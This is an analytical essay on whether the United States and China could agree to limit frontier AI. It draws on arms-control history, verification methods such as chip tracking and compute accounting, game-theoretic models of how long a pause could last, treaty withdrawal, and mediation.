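Successful negotiators have often left each country an alternative to what they restricted. The nuclear powers could test underground, the navies could build cruisers and chemical companies could sell replacements. An AI limit meant only to slow development could make a similar compromise by allowing algorithmic research. But that research could defeat an agreement meant to prevent superintelligence, so the strictest proposals rule it out and lose one of the easiest ways to win consent.

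### Arguments from history

People who think AI limits are hopeless often argue that great powers never give up a decisive technology, and that controls fail anyway. They can cite the failed Baruch Plan, the secret Soviet laboratories, and older cases such as Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers evaded in the early nineteenth century.

The Washington treaty is strong evidence against the first part of this argument. Battleships were the most important weapons of their time, and the three leading navies scrapped many of them. The country with the greatest capacity to build more gave up the most. The treaty limited battleships without abolishing them, as a ceiling would do for AI. The CFC-11 case shows that a limit can be worthwhile despite violations, but this doesn't hold if even one violation would be disastrous. People who fear superintelligence believe one would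 be, so the record of imperfect treaties should reassure them less than it reassures others.

Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) draws two lessons for AI from the Baruch Plan: agreements are especially hard to make with dictatorships, and limited, targeted enforcement may be more practical than a single international monopoly. The second lesson fits the later success of narrower agreements. The first is incomplete, since American officials also preferred to keep their bombs, and the Soviet Union later signed and kept the test ban.

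Supporters of limits make the opposite mistake when they treat any treaty between enemies as proof that an AI treaty is possible. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, cites the American and Soviet agreements of the 1970s on long-range nuclear weapons, known as SALT. Those agreements show that bitter rivals can cooperate on matters of survival. But each side already had enough weapons to destroy the other, so it could accept a limit without fearing that it would soon be helpless. If a small lead in AI could quickly become overwhelming, neither power would have that reassurance.

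These four cases also give supporters little precedent for intrusive verification. Only the Baruch Plan depended on foreign inspectors, and it failed. Later agreements are more encouraging. Finke notes that START, the 1991 treaty to reduce American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, had detailed rules for verifying compliance. But both countries accepted those rules only near the end of the Cold War, after decades of experience with arms control.

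Sceptics also tend to make their case with weapons that governments kept, and supporters with treaties that governments signed. Looking only at signed treaties makes restriction seem too easy, because governments seldom negotiate seriously over things they are determined to keep. It seems too hard if we look only at famous weapons, because those that governments decided not to build leave historians less to study.

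Whether a treaty looks successful also depends on when it is judged. The Washington treaty looked like a success to many people in 1930 but like a failure by 1941. In 1975 nobody outside the Soviet Union knew how badly its leaders were already violating the Biological Weapons Convention. Countries may also be secretly violating some treaties that now look successful.

*Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study for the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, examined many agreements from between the world wars and concluded that they could supply "historical precedent for nearly any sophisticated argument one chooses to advance". Zaidi and Dafoe are similarly cautious about drawing lessons from the Baruch Plan, because one different event could have changed the result. They recommend studying how leaders formed their beliefs and made decisions, instead of relying mainly on whether the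 plan succeeded.

Four cases are too few to estimate the odds of an AI agreement, but they are enough to reject the claim that rivals never limit their most important weapons. They give much less reason to think rivals would agree to restrict research. Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention included a research ban, which the two superpowers removed. The Baruch Plan would have allowed only an international authority to study atomic explosives, and the Soviet Union would not accept the plan. An agreement to stop American and Chinese researchers from looking for better AI methods would have to succeed where both attempts failed.

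## Whether cheating could be detected

Between the world wars, navies could count each other's battleships without inspectors. A limit on frontier AI would probably need people or devices inside the other side's data centres. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this kind of access is the main obstacle to arms control. They say fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why agreements are rare, because a country could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere. But inspectors also learn things unrelated to the agreement. For example, an inspector checking a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base.

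### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman model two countries, one that might arm and one that wants to check whether it has. Monitoring must make catching a violation likely enough that the first country would not gain by cheating. That likelihood must be higher for weapons that a country could build quickly or that would greatly change the balance of power. But if monitoring reveals too much, the checking country would gain more by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the agreement.

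The two countries can make a deal only if the chance of detection needed to deter cheating is no higher than the chance the inspected country can safely allow. If deterrence requires a 60% chance, but the inspected country can safely allow only enough access for a 40% chance, no inspection scheme will satisfy both. If a less revealing method raised the safe level to 70%, any chance of detection from 60% to 70% would work. A country that already has a 60% chance of detecting cheating with its own spies and satellites doesn't need inspectors.

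Iraq shows what can happen when the two requirements conflict. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. They wanted to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that had hidden the programmes and also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and that interpretation contributed to the 2003 war. A government that refuses AI inspectors might likewise have a reason other than hiding a violation.

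Between the wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces because they would have revealed how little it had in stock. Khrushchev had a similar fear during the test-ban talks.

The treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles in 1987 is a more hopeful case. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself, and the negotiators eventually agreed on narrower ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes one of the tools. The Soviet Union had two missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which the treaty banned. Inspectors told them apart without seeing inside by measuring the neutrons they gave off.

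Coe and Vaynman looked closely at only three settings, so they can't say how often the trade-off decides the outcome. But those settings differ widely, and in each, the governments' own records show officials worrying about what inspectors would see.

### Why AI is a hard case

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two measures to explain why some are harder to control than others. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might learn.

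Nuclear technology does badly on the first measure, because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But it has few uses, so countries can let inspectors into nuclear plants without exposing the rest of their armed forces. Warships are the reverse, because they are easy to recognise but navies use them for many tasks. Technologies that do badly on both measures, such as anti-satellite weapons, fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a dead zone, where almost no agreements have emerged. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a complete ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that inspections would reveal too much about other American space systems.

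Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They suggest that governments watch how rivals behave instead of limiting what they can build, though they concede that this catches violations only after the damage is done. That might be acceptable for drones, but it would be useless against a superintelligence that had already escaped control.

Their forecast, however, is about limits on military AI. A ceiling on training compute would apply to every large model, so inspectors would not have to decide whether a model was military. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1930s, when governments could have made mechanised armies easier to limit by banning all motor vehicles. The ban would have done civilians enormous harm. A compute ceiling would also restrict civilian technology to make violations easier to see, but people could keep using the models they already had.

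Inspectors would still have to distinguish training a model from running one for customers, which could expose secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections of civilian companies to be less dangerous than inspections of military bases. Privately owned data centres should therefore be less dangerous to inspect, though this advantage is smaller where the armed forces use the same chips.

### The available checks

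*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a country's declared AI work follows the rules, and that the country is doing no large undeclared work, on either known or hidden chips. A country that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever task inspectors did less well, so excellent inspections of known sites would provide little assurance if nobody could find hidden ones.

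The lead times in the table come mainly from Scher and Thiergart.

| Check | What it can reveal | Access it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production records and a chip registry | New chips that never reach a declared site | Factory records and reports from owners | Less than a year for a registry |
| Location signals from chips | Chips that have moved | Secure hardware on or beside each chip | At least two years for new chips; two to three for add-on devices |
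| Inspections and cameras | Missing or extra chips at declared sites | Entry to data centres | Now |
| Satellites and electricity records | Large undeclared sites | None for satellites; help from utilities for electricity records | Now, for sites of about 10 megawatts or more |
| Records of computation | Banned training on known chips | Logs, network traffic, power measurements or security features in chips | Now only with very intrusive access; confidential methods need years of work |
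| Interviews and whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | Contact with staff, and legal protection for them | Now |
| Intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | No permission | Now |

Scher and Thiergart made their estimates in November 2024, but the time since then can't simply be subtracted from the longer ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) still lists checks on what chips are doing among the methods that need significant research.

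**Counting and locating chips.** New chips are easier to track than old ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think tracking new chips would work today because so few companies can make the essential parts. Only three, for example, make the fast memory that AI chips use. Using Epoch AI's data, they report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest.

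Chips could also report where they are. Servers around the world would send a chip a signal and time its reply, which can arrive quickly only if the chip is nearby. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key to prove its identity. This would reveal only a rough location and spare both countries many inspections, but nobody has shown that the key would be safe from a determined government with physical access to the chip.

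**Visiting declared sites.** Inspectors could start by counting a random sample of a country's declared chips and installing cameras to show whether any were removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as usable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. Moving chips into fewer data centres would make inspections easier.

**Looking for undeclared sites.** A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large, distinctive cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software analysing satellite images identified every data centre in its sample above that size but missed all four below it. The test was very small, and intelligence agencies may do better. Smaller sites have the same kind of cooling as hospitals and hotels. Electricity records can help because data centres draw steady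 power day and night, but so do some factories and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government actively hiding a site could conceal one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end of that range would be difficult.

**Checking what chips computed.** Baker and colleagues describe three technical sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The security features would reveal the most, but China and the United States would each have reason to distrust features designed by the other's companies. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to avoid this problem by recording the traffic into and out of a data centre.

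A simpler method is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. Chips used together to train a large model must exchange far more data than chips used to answer customers' requests. Scher and Thiergart find this method especially promising because it needs only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to a company's code, although inspectors would still have to visit the site.

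Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies can uncover violations that no sensor would detect. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Offering asylum to informants' families might encourage more people to come forward. These methods are ready to use, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Other countries also can't easily check a spy agency's accusation.

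Baker and colleagues conclude that several of these methods could eventually each provide strong evidence independently, so that one could fail without ruining the system. They also say that a capable government could probably defeat the technical methods until researchers have done much more development and testing.

### One ceiling, from chip count to training record

Suppose two countries agree to Scher and colleagues' ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, and one declares a data centre with 10,000 H100s. Inspectors compare the factory's delivery records with the registry, then visit the site and check the serial numbers on a random sample of chips. If chips are missing, the country has to explain where they went.

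The inspectors next work out how much the site could have computed. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for adding up each customer's use of a cloud company's chips:

*Compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak used × seconds of use*

If a site has 10,000 chips that can each perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and they run at half that speed, the site performs about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. That is 26 times a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, which the site could reach in about 28 hours. The chip count alone is therefore weak evidence of whether the country has complied.

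The operator now has to show what the chips did. Suppose its log attributes 95% of the month's computing to customers and 3% to training one permitted model, with 2% unexplained. Inspectors check the total against power measurements and network records. They also rerun a random sample of the declared jobs on a small cluster that both countries have secured, to see whether the results match. Small differences don't necessarily mean cheating, because AI chips don't always produce exactly the same output when they repeat a job.

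The operator provides the permitted model's code, data and snapshots saved during training. Inspectors rerun parts of the training to check that one snapshot leads to the next. The run used about 7.8 × 10²³ operations, so it needed approval but stayed below the ceiling. The secure cluster should let inspectors confirm this without taking away a copy of the model, much as inspectors used the neutron detector to identify a missile without learning its design.

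The unexplained 2% comes to about 5 × 10²³ operations, half the ceiling, so two such months would reach it. A country with a hundred such sites would have 52 times the ceiling in unexplained computing every month. With a limit this low, inspectors would have to watch groups of chips directly or restrict the connections between them, because subtracting the legitimate work from the total would not be enough.

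A higher ceiling would be much easier to verify. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals for a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, which the same site would need more than three years to reach. But that is twice the estimated compute for Grok 4, so to make verification easier, negotiators would have to let developers train models larger than Grok 4.

If inspectors could not trust their equipment, the last resort would be to switch chips off and let the rival confirm that they stayed off. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that this would make restraint far more expensive, because those chips would no longer earn income from serving customers. It would also work only for chips that inspectors knew about.

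### Checking a ban on research

A research ban is harder to verify because a researcher can test a new idea with very little equipment. According to an analysis Scher cites, developers created about half of the improvements behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

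Researchers need more chips to find out whether an idea works on a large scale, because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in bigger ones. Checking large training runs against the draft treaty's list of approved methods would stop a country from using the results of secret research in its largest data centres, though it would not uncover the research itself.

Scher sets out 28 possible measures, some of them familiar from other industries. Permanent auditors could work inside AI companies, as American nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. Employees from different departments could regularly sign statements that their company was not doing banned research. An AI system could screen a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would need to know, though, that the system had checked all the code and that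 nobody had tampered with it.

Scher relies most on whistleblowers and intelligence to detect secret projects. International inspectors might also search suspected sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to request such inspections, which the inspected country can't refuse, but no member has ever used this right. If governments are unwilling to request inspections, the right to do so may not deter much cheating.

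A legal ban would discourage many people even without perfect detection. Scher guesses that research on frontier AI would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate is more plausible for companies and university researchers, who have careers and investors to lose, than for a government laboratory acting on orders.

AI systems that can do research themselves would make cheating harder to detect. A secret project would no longer need many human experts, so there would be fewer people to interview or recruit as informants. Inspectors could monitor what AI systems do on known chips, which would raise fewer privacy objections than monitoring people. But this would not help with chips they had not found.

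Even effective checks could do harm, because governments could suppress legitimate science or political opponents with software that monitors researchers or powers to search their computers. A compute ceiling would require much less surveillance of individuals.

### Where experts disagree

Scher and Thiergart think governments with enough political will could verify many AI agreements soon, using inspectors where the technology isn't ready. Fujimoto and Benz, however, argue that arms control is unprepared for AI. Nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that experts accept, but nobody can measure in advance whether an AI system will behave dangerously.

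The two sides disagree partly because they consider different promises. Fujimoto and Benz are mainly concerned with military AI and how it might behave, while Scher and Thiergart focus largely on finding chips and limiting training. One can count a country's chips without being able to predict what its models will do. Fujimoto and Benz's objection is therefore strongest against an agreement to build only safe systems, and weaker against a compute ceiling.

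The optimists' argument also depends on a level of access that rivals have rarely allowed. While verification technology is unfinished, inspectors have to see more to make up for it, which worsens the trade-off between transparency and security. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments will want an agreement enough to accept this. Coe and Vaynman's history suggests that many would refuse even if they intended to comply.

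Political change might make a government more willing to take the risk. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that a new leader or social unrest can create enough uncertainty that rivals who expect deception will try an agreement with intensive verification. Better technology could also help by letting inspectors check the same thing while learning less.

Hidden chips would remain a problem even if both governments opened every declared site. Koopmanschap and Barten expect searches for these chips to fail before other checks do, because better algorithms will let developers build dangerous models with fewer chips. The best time to start counting chips is therefore before an agreement, while a dangerous project still needs a site large enough to find. On present evidence, the two powers could probably verify a high ceiling on training compute with inspectors and existing tools. A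 low ceiling would need technology still in development, and a research ban would depend heavily on people being willing to talk.

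## Whether promises would hold as the balance of power shifts

Inspectors can show a government that its rival is keeping an agreement now, but not that the rival will still want to keep it in two years, when it may be stronger. This commitment problem can stop the two governments from signing at all.

### A bargain that fails because of next year

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why countries fight when both could avoid the losses of war by agreeing on a similar outcome in advance. Two of his answers were that leaders hide their strength and bluff, and that they can't commit to a deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traced several kinds of commitment problem to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power.

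Suppose two countries share an income of 100 a year. A war would permanently destroy a tenth of it and give the winner the rest. Today each has an even chance of winning, so each would expect 45 a year from a war, and both would prefer to split the income equally. But both know that from next year one of them would have an 80% chance of winning. That country could then expect 72 a year from a war and would accept no less in peace, leaving its rival at most 28. The declining country therefore does better to fight now. Even if the rising country gave its rival the whole 100 this year, the rival's expected total income by the fifth year would be higher if it had fought.

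According to Powell, governments that care enough about the future will fight if the shift in the chance of winning, multiplied by the share of income that survives a war, is larger than the share that a war destroys. In the example, the shift is 0.3 and the surviving share is 0.9, so the product is 0.27, well above the 0.1 that a war destroys. If the rising country's chance grew only to 60%, the product would be 0.09, and the two countries could stay at peace.

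Neither country in the example is aggressive or mistaken about the other. Fearon stresses that the declining country attacks because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. Before 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing strength. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing.

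### Why AI makes commitment harder

Russia's army grew over years, but the American lead in AI is only about seven months. If AI starts to automate AI research, the balance could shift faster than governments can renegotiate.

Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly often keep their word because cheating would lose them future cooperation. Fearon illustrates why this can fail with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The shooter wouldn't have to fear retaliation, because the other gunslinger would be dead. A country that expected breaking out of an AI agreement to be decisive would likewise not expect its rival to be able to punish it.

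Negotiators would also bargain over chips, which are themselves a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. American officials might similarly refuse to relax chip controls in return for Chinese restraint, because China would still have the chips if the restraint ended. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses Fearon's theory to argue that such problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one country approaches superintelligence.

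Research by the political scientists Debs and Monteiro is more hopeful. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, they found that a military build-up does not cause war if rivals can see all of it and it takes time to produce an advantage. The rival can threaten to attack before the balance shifts, so nobody starts the build-up. War then happens only if states are uncertain about what the other side is doing. This makes verification more valuable, but the finding is less reassuring for AI research, which is hard to observe.

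### How long a pause could last

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how long two rivals could sustain a pause. The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop making AI more capable for 36 months but continue safety research, and either could secretly break the pause.

Gan gives survival a value of 1 and strategic control a value of 4. The two countries share control equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. To score each outcome, Gan multiplies the value of what a country would have by its chance of avoiding catastrophe, then subtracts the country's costs.

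| Outcome for one country | Value if it survives | Chance of catastrophe | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation: both pause | 3 | 10% | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breakout: it advances and its rival doesn't respond | 5 | 20% | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Race: both advance | 3 | 40% | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: it pauses while its rival advances | 1 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but each would do even better by resuming development while the other paused. In the game by Roussel and colleagues, a high enough risk of catastrophe removed this incentive to cheat. In Gan's example the incentive remains, so whether the pause holds depends on how likely cheating is to be caught in time.

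A country that discovers a breakout within its response window resumes its own work, and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. With a 32% chance of timely discovery, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, the same as complying. The shorter the window, the more monitoring it takes to reach 32%. But each country will pay at most 1.5 for monitoring, because that is how much more it gets from cooperating than from racing. The pause can therefore hold only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperation. With Gan's numbers, this means:

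*27 × 0.383 ÷ response window in months ≤ 1.5*

The 27 is the assumed cost of monitoring that averages one discovery a month. The 0.383 measures the temptation to cheat. It is the natural logarithm of 2.2 ÷ 1.5, where 2.2 is the gain from breakout and 1.5 is the gain from cooperation, both measured against a race. The window must be at least 6.9 months.

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen models, so the leader has 12 months to respond. Catching up takes twice the follower's six-month lag because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's work and has less left to learn as it draws closer. Enough monitoring costs each country 0.86.

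Compute keeps growing during the pause, though. Gan assumes it doubles every six months, so a secret project that starts later begins with the same models but many more chips. The follower's catch-up time falls to 8.6 months one year into the pause and 5.7 months after two years, even though the gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed. It drops below the required 6.9 months at month 18.9. From then on, the burden of sufficient monitoring outweighs the benefit of the pause, and both countries would rather race.

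The table shows how the date changes when Gan alters one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The country that discovers cheating needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
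| The follower has as much compute as the leader and no longer learns from it | Never starts |
| The follower would get 40% of control in a race instead of half | 2.9 |

Matched safety research makes the pause safer, which raises the cooperation score from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less reason to cheat and will pay more for monitoring.

Gan's baseline probably overstates how long cooperation between the United States and China could last. It assumes that the follower's own research equals what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce, but the Institute for Progress estimates that China's training compute is about 6% of America's. In Gan's case closest to that estimate, where the follower's research equals what about 7% of the leader's compute would produce, cooperation can hold only until month 8.

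Plan A's five-year pause would be harder to maintain. The plan would give China more than half as much compute as the United States, which is fairer but leaves less time to respond. In Gan's model, a follower with half the leader's compute and no need to learn from the leader could catch up in six months. At the model's baseline cost of monitoring, two such countries could not begin a pause.

### What the model leaves out

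Gan invented the scores for survival and control and says no evidence guides them, so month 18.9 is an illustration, not a forecast. The shrinking window is a more robust result, since it appears in every case Gan tries where the countries have any time to respond. The window shrinks because compute grows, and it would stop shrinking if the stock of chips stopped growing.

With a 32% chance of discovery, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence would hardly accept those odds. By Gan's formula, cutting a cheater's chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring. At the start of the pause, that would lower each country's payoff by about 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

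In Gan's model, the only downside of monitoring is the resources it uses. The model leaves out the risk that inspectors will learn military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Gan also assumes that every discovery is true and public, whereas real governments would argue about ambiguous evidence.

Even when all the conditions hold, a race remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing course alone. If each government expects the other to cheat, both will cheat. Good terms make cooperation possible, but each government would still have to expect the other to cooperate.

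The threat to resume work can also stop being believable if a race looks too dangerous. When Gan replaces the assumed 40% risk with the 80% that a simulated race produces, the leader would rather keep waiting than resume work in response to a breakout, so the follower has no reason to fear being caught. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the threat to be believable, but cooperation can then last only until month 10.4. Governments that believed the worst warnings about AI would therefore need another way to punish cheating, such as sanctions or disrupting the offender's project.

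### How treaties end

Governments can also leave a treaty openly. Finke examined eight arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none set out a goal that would end the whole treaty once the parties reached it. Their termination clauses mostly cover early withdrawal by a country. Omitting a withdrawal clause doesn't fully prevent countries from leaving, because international law still allows withdrawal in some circumstances, including certain fundamental and unforeseen changes.

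Finke recommends a five-year term for a ceiling on training compute. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the ceiling, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. A country could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

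Finke chose a four-month notice period for withdrawal by imagining that a country outside the agreement buys enough chips to reach the ceiling and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. About 28% of 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

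Four months' notice would make an open withdrawal less dangerous than a secret breakout, but a government could prepare before giving notice, as the Soviet Union did before it resumed nuclear testing in 1961. The five-year term is also far longer than Gan's baseline pause. Finke's ceiling would need cheaper monitoring or slower growth in compute than Gan assumes, or frequent reviews that let the parties tighten their checks.

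### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and New START

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range nuclear missiles. As a limit on frontier AI would, it covered technology that neither side had fully developed and that might have given one of them an advantage. It had no end date, but, like the 1963 test ban, it let a party withdraw because of "extraordinary events".

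The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered defences against missiles from terrorists or "rogue states", and pointed out that the Soviet Union, the other original party, no longer existed. His case did not rest on Russian cheating. The treaty ended after 30 years because the stronger party no longer thought it worth keeping, and the requirement to cite "extraordinary events" when withdrawing did little to stop it. An American president could likewise leave an AI agreement by pointing to a third country's progress, even if China had complied fully.

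New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times article *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) recounts the treaty's decline. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2021 the two countries extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it allowed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the limits.

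In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. President Trump ignored the offer because he wanted a new treaty that included China. New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the world's two largest nuclear arsenals uncapped for the first time in more than 50 years. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, who said an extension would not have benefited the United States even if it had been legally possible. He objected to a treaty with only one other nuclear power while China was building up its arsenal. Russia replied that Britain and France should be included too.

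China refuses to join such talks, saying its forces are not on the same scale. It has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). When the three presidents met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed only to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Hilotin's *'No winners in nuclear war'* (2026) reported no deadline for the dialogue and no commitment to a new treaty.

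The end of New START supports two opposite conclusions about AI. The United States and Russia both said they were observing the treaty's limits for three years after Russia suspended it, so promises can last after inspections stop. But each country already had enough weapons to retaliate, so it would have gained little from minor cheating, which might not be true of AI. The dispute over including China also shows how a growing outside power can undermine an agreement between two others. China's refusal to limit its smaller arsenal suggests that it would resist any AI agreement that fixed it in second place.

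Neither side suddenly became much stronger when New START expired, but both could when an AI pause ends. If compute doubled every six months during a five-year pause, the two countries would end it with about a thousand times as much, all of it available for a new race. A pause would probably discourage investment and slow this growth, but negotiators would still have to decide what happens to the chips when the pause ends.

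### Keeping promises at home

An American president can sign a treaty, but two-thirds of the senators voting must approve it. That usually takes votes from both parties, and winning them can require concessions, such as Kennedy's promise of extensive underground nuclear testing. A president can avoid the vote by making an executive agreement instead, but the next president can abandon it just as easily. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement this way, then left, rejoined and gave notice of withdrawal again as presidents changed.

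The need for Senate approval makes a treaty harder to join but not much harder to leave. The Senate had approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, yet Bush withdrew from it without a Senate vote. Writing the limits into American law would give China more assurance, since a new president would need Congress to repeal them. A later Congress could still do so, and Powell mentions one Congress's inability to bind another as a source of commitment problems.

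Chinese leaders don't face this kind of vote, so they could probably approve an agreement faster, but they could also reverse it faster and with less public warning. American officials might worry that China would quietly abandon the agreement, while Chinese officials might worry that the United States would abandon it after the next election.

Finke expects developers who think a limit will lapse to spend its last months preparing to expand, and interested groups to focus their lobbying on the renewal decision. Companies that buy more chips to serve their customers could also shorten the response window without breaking any rule.

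### What could make promises last

Small steps can prevent a sudden shift in power. Powell models one country giving up territory to another a little at a time. As long as each concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, neither country has reason to fight. Bargaining can break down over territory such as a mountain pass, where one more concession would suddenly make the country receiving it much stronger.

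An AI agreement could also raise or lower its ceiling in small steps, but a model that can automate AI research might be the equivalent of the mountain pass. Xue Lan has warned that companies may not see such a line coming. Small steps are therefore safer for early measures, such as counting chips, than for deciding how close to superintelligence the two countries may go.

**Reciprocal controls over chips.** Finke discusses proposals in which each member would hold a digital key to the others' AI infrastructure and could stop development by withholding its key. A country could then respond to cheating without joining a race. This resembles what Fearon calls compensation, in which a rising power gives up some of its new strength so that others have less reason to attack. The Baruch Plan would have spread atomic plants among several countries for a similar reason.

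The equipment doesn't exist yet, and it wouldn't work on hidden chips. It would also let each government threaten the other's economy, because the same chips run ordinary services. Washington might withhold its key during a crisis over Taiwan, or Beijing might withhold its own during a trade dispute. Limiting the growth of the total stock of chips would be less intrusive and would slow Gan's clock directly, though companies would lose sales.

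A country is less likely to break an agreement that makes it richer or safer. Finke thinks a good reputation would matter more to governments if breaking a promise put valuable trade at risk. In Gan's model, the country that gains least from cooperating can decide how long the pause lasts, so helping that country does the most good.

More chips would make the agreement more attractive to China, but would also let it catch up faster if it cheated. Offering China safety research, income from AI services, and access to existing models on monitored chips would reward cooperation without making a breakout much easier.

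## What mediators without coercive power can do

Governments that distrust each other's promises sometimes ask a third party for help. Few third parties could reward or punish both the United States and China, so a mediator on AI would probably have to work without leverage.

### Three roles and where influence comes from

*International Mediation* (Zartman and Touval, 1985) describes three roles for mediators. A communicator carries messages between governments that are afraid to contact each other, and may hold one side's concession until the other has made its own. A formulator suggests terms that neither side has thought of. A manipulator changes what the parties stand to gain or lose, for example by offering money or threatening to back the other side.

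A mediator without leverage can still carry messages and propose formulas. Zartman and Touval use a broader definition of "leverage" that includes the parties' own need for a way out. In their eight case studies, this need mattered more than aid or threats. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier who mediated between India and Pakistan in 1966, used this need by threatening to call off the talks. A weak mediator can make the same threat, but it works only if both sides want the talks to continue.

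Governments choose mediators for what they can deliver, even if the mediators aren't impartial. Pakistan accepted Kosygin as mediator, although Moscow was close to India, because it expected him to bring India to an agreement. Small and medium-sized states have their own motives for mediating, since it brings them prestige and can help them avoid taking sides.

People who aren't official mediators can do some of the same work. *Formal and Quasi Mediators in International Disputes* (1991) points out that they may even belong to one of the opposing sides. One example is Norman Cousins, the American editor who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev.

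### Why a mediator who only wants peace may not be believed

Rivals often risk war because each is unsure how willing the other is to fight. A mediator who knew could tell them. In *Which Side Are You On?* (2002; final version 2003), Kydd uses a model to examine when the rivals would believe the mediator.

Suppose countries A and B dispute something worth 100 points, of which A holds 60. In a war, A could expect to get 40 points and B 60, before subtracting the damage from fighting. That damage would be 30 points for A and anything from 0 to 40 for B, and only B knows its own figure. There is therefore an even chance that B would rather fight than keep its 40 points. A can reduce the danger by offering B more, but it doesn't want to concede more than it has to.

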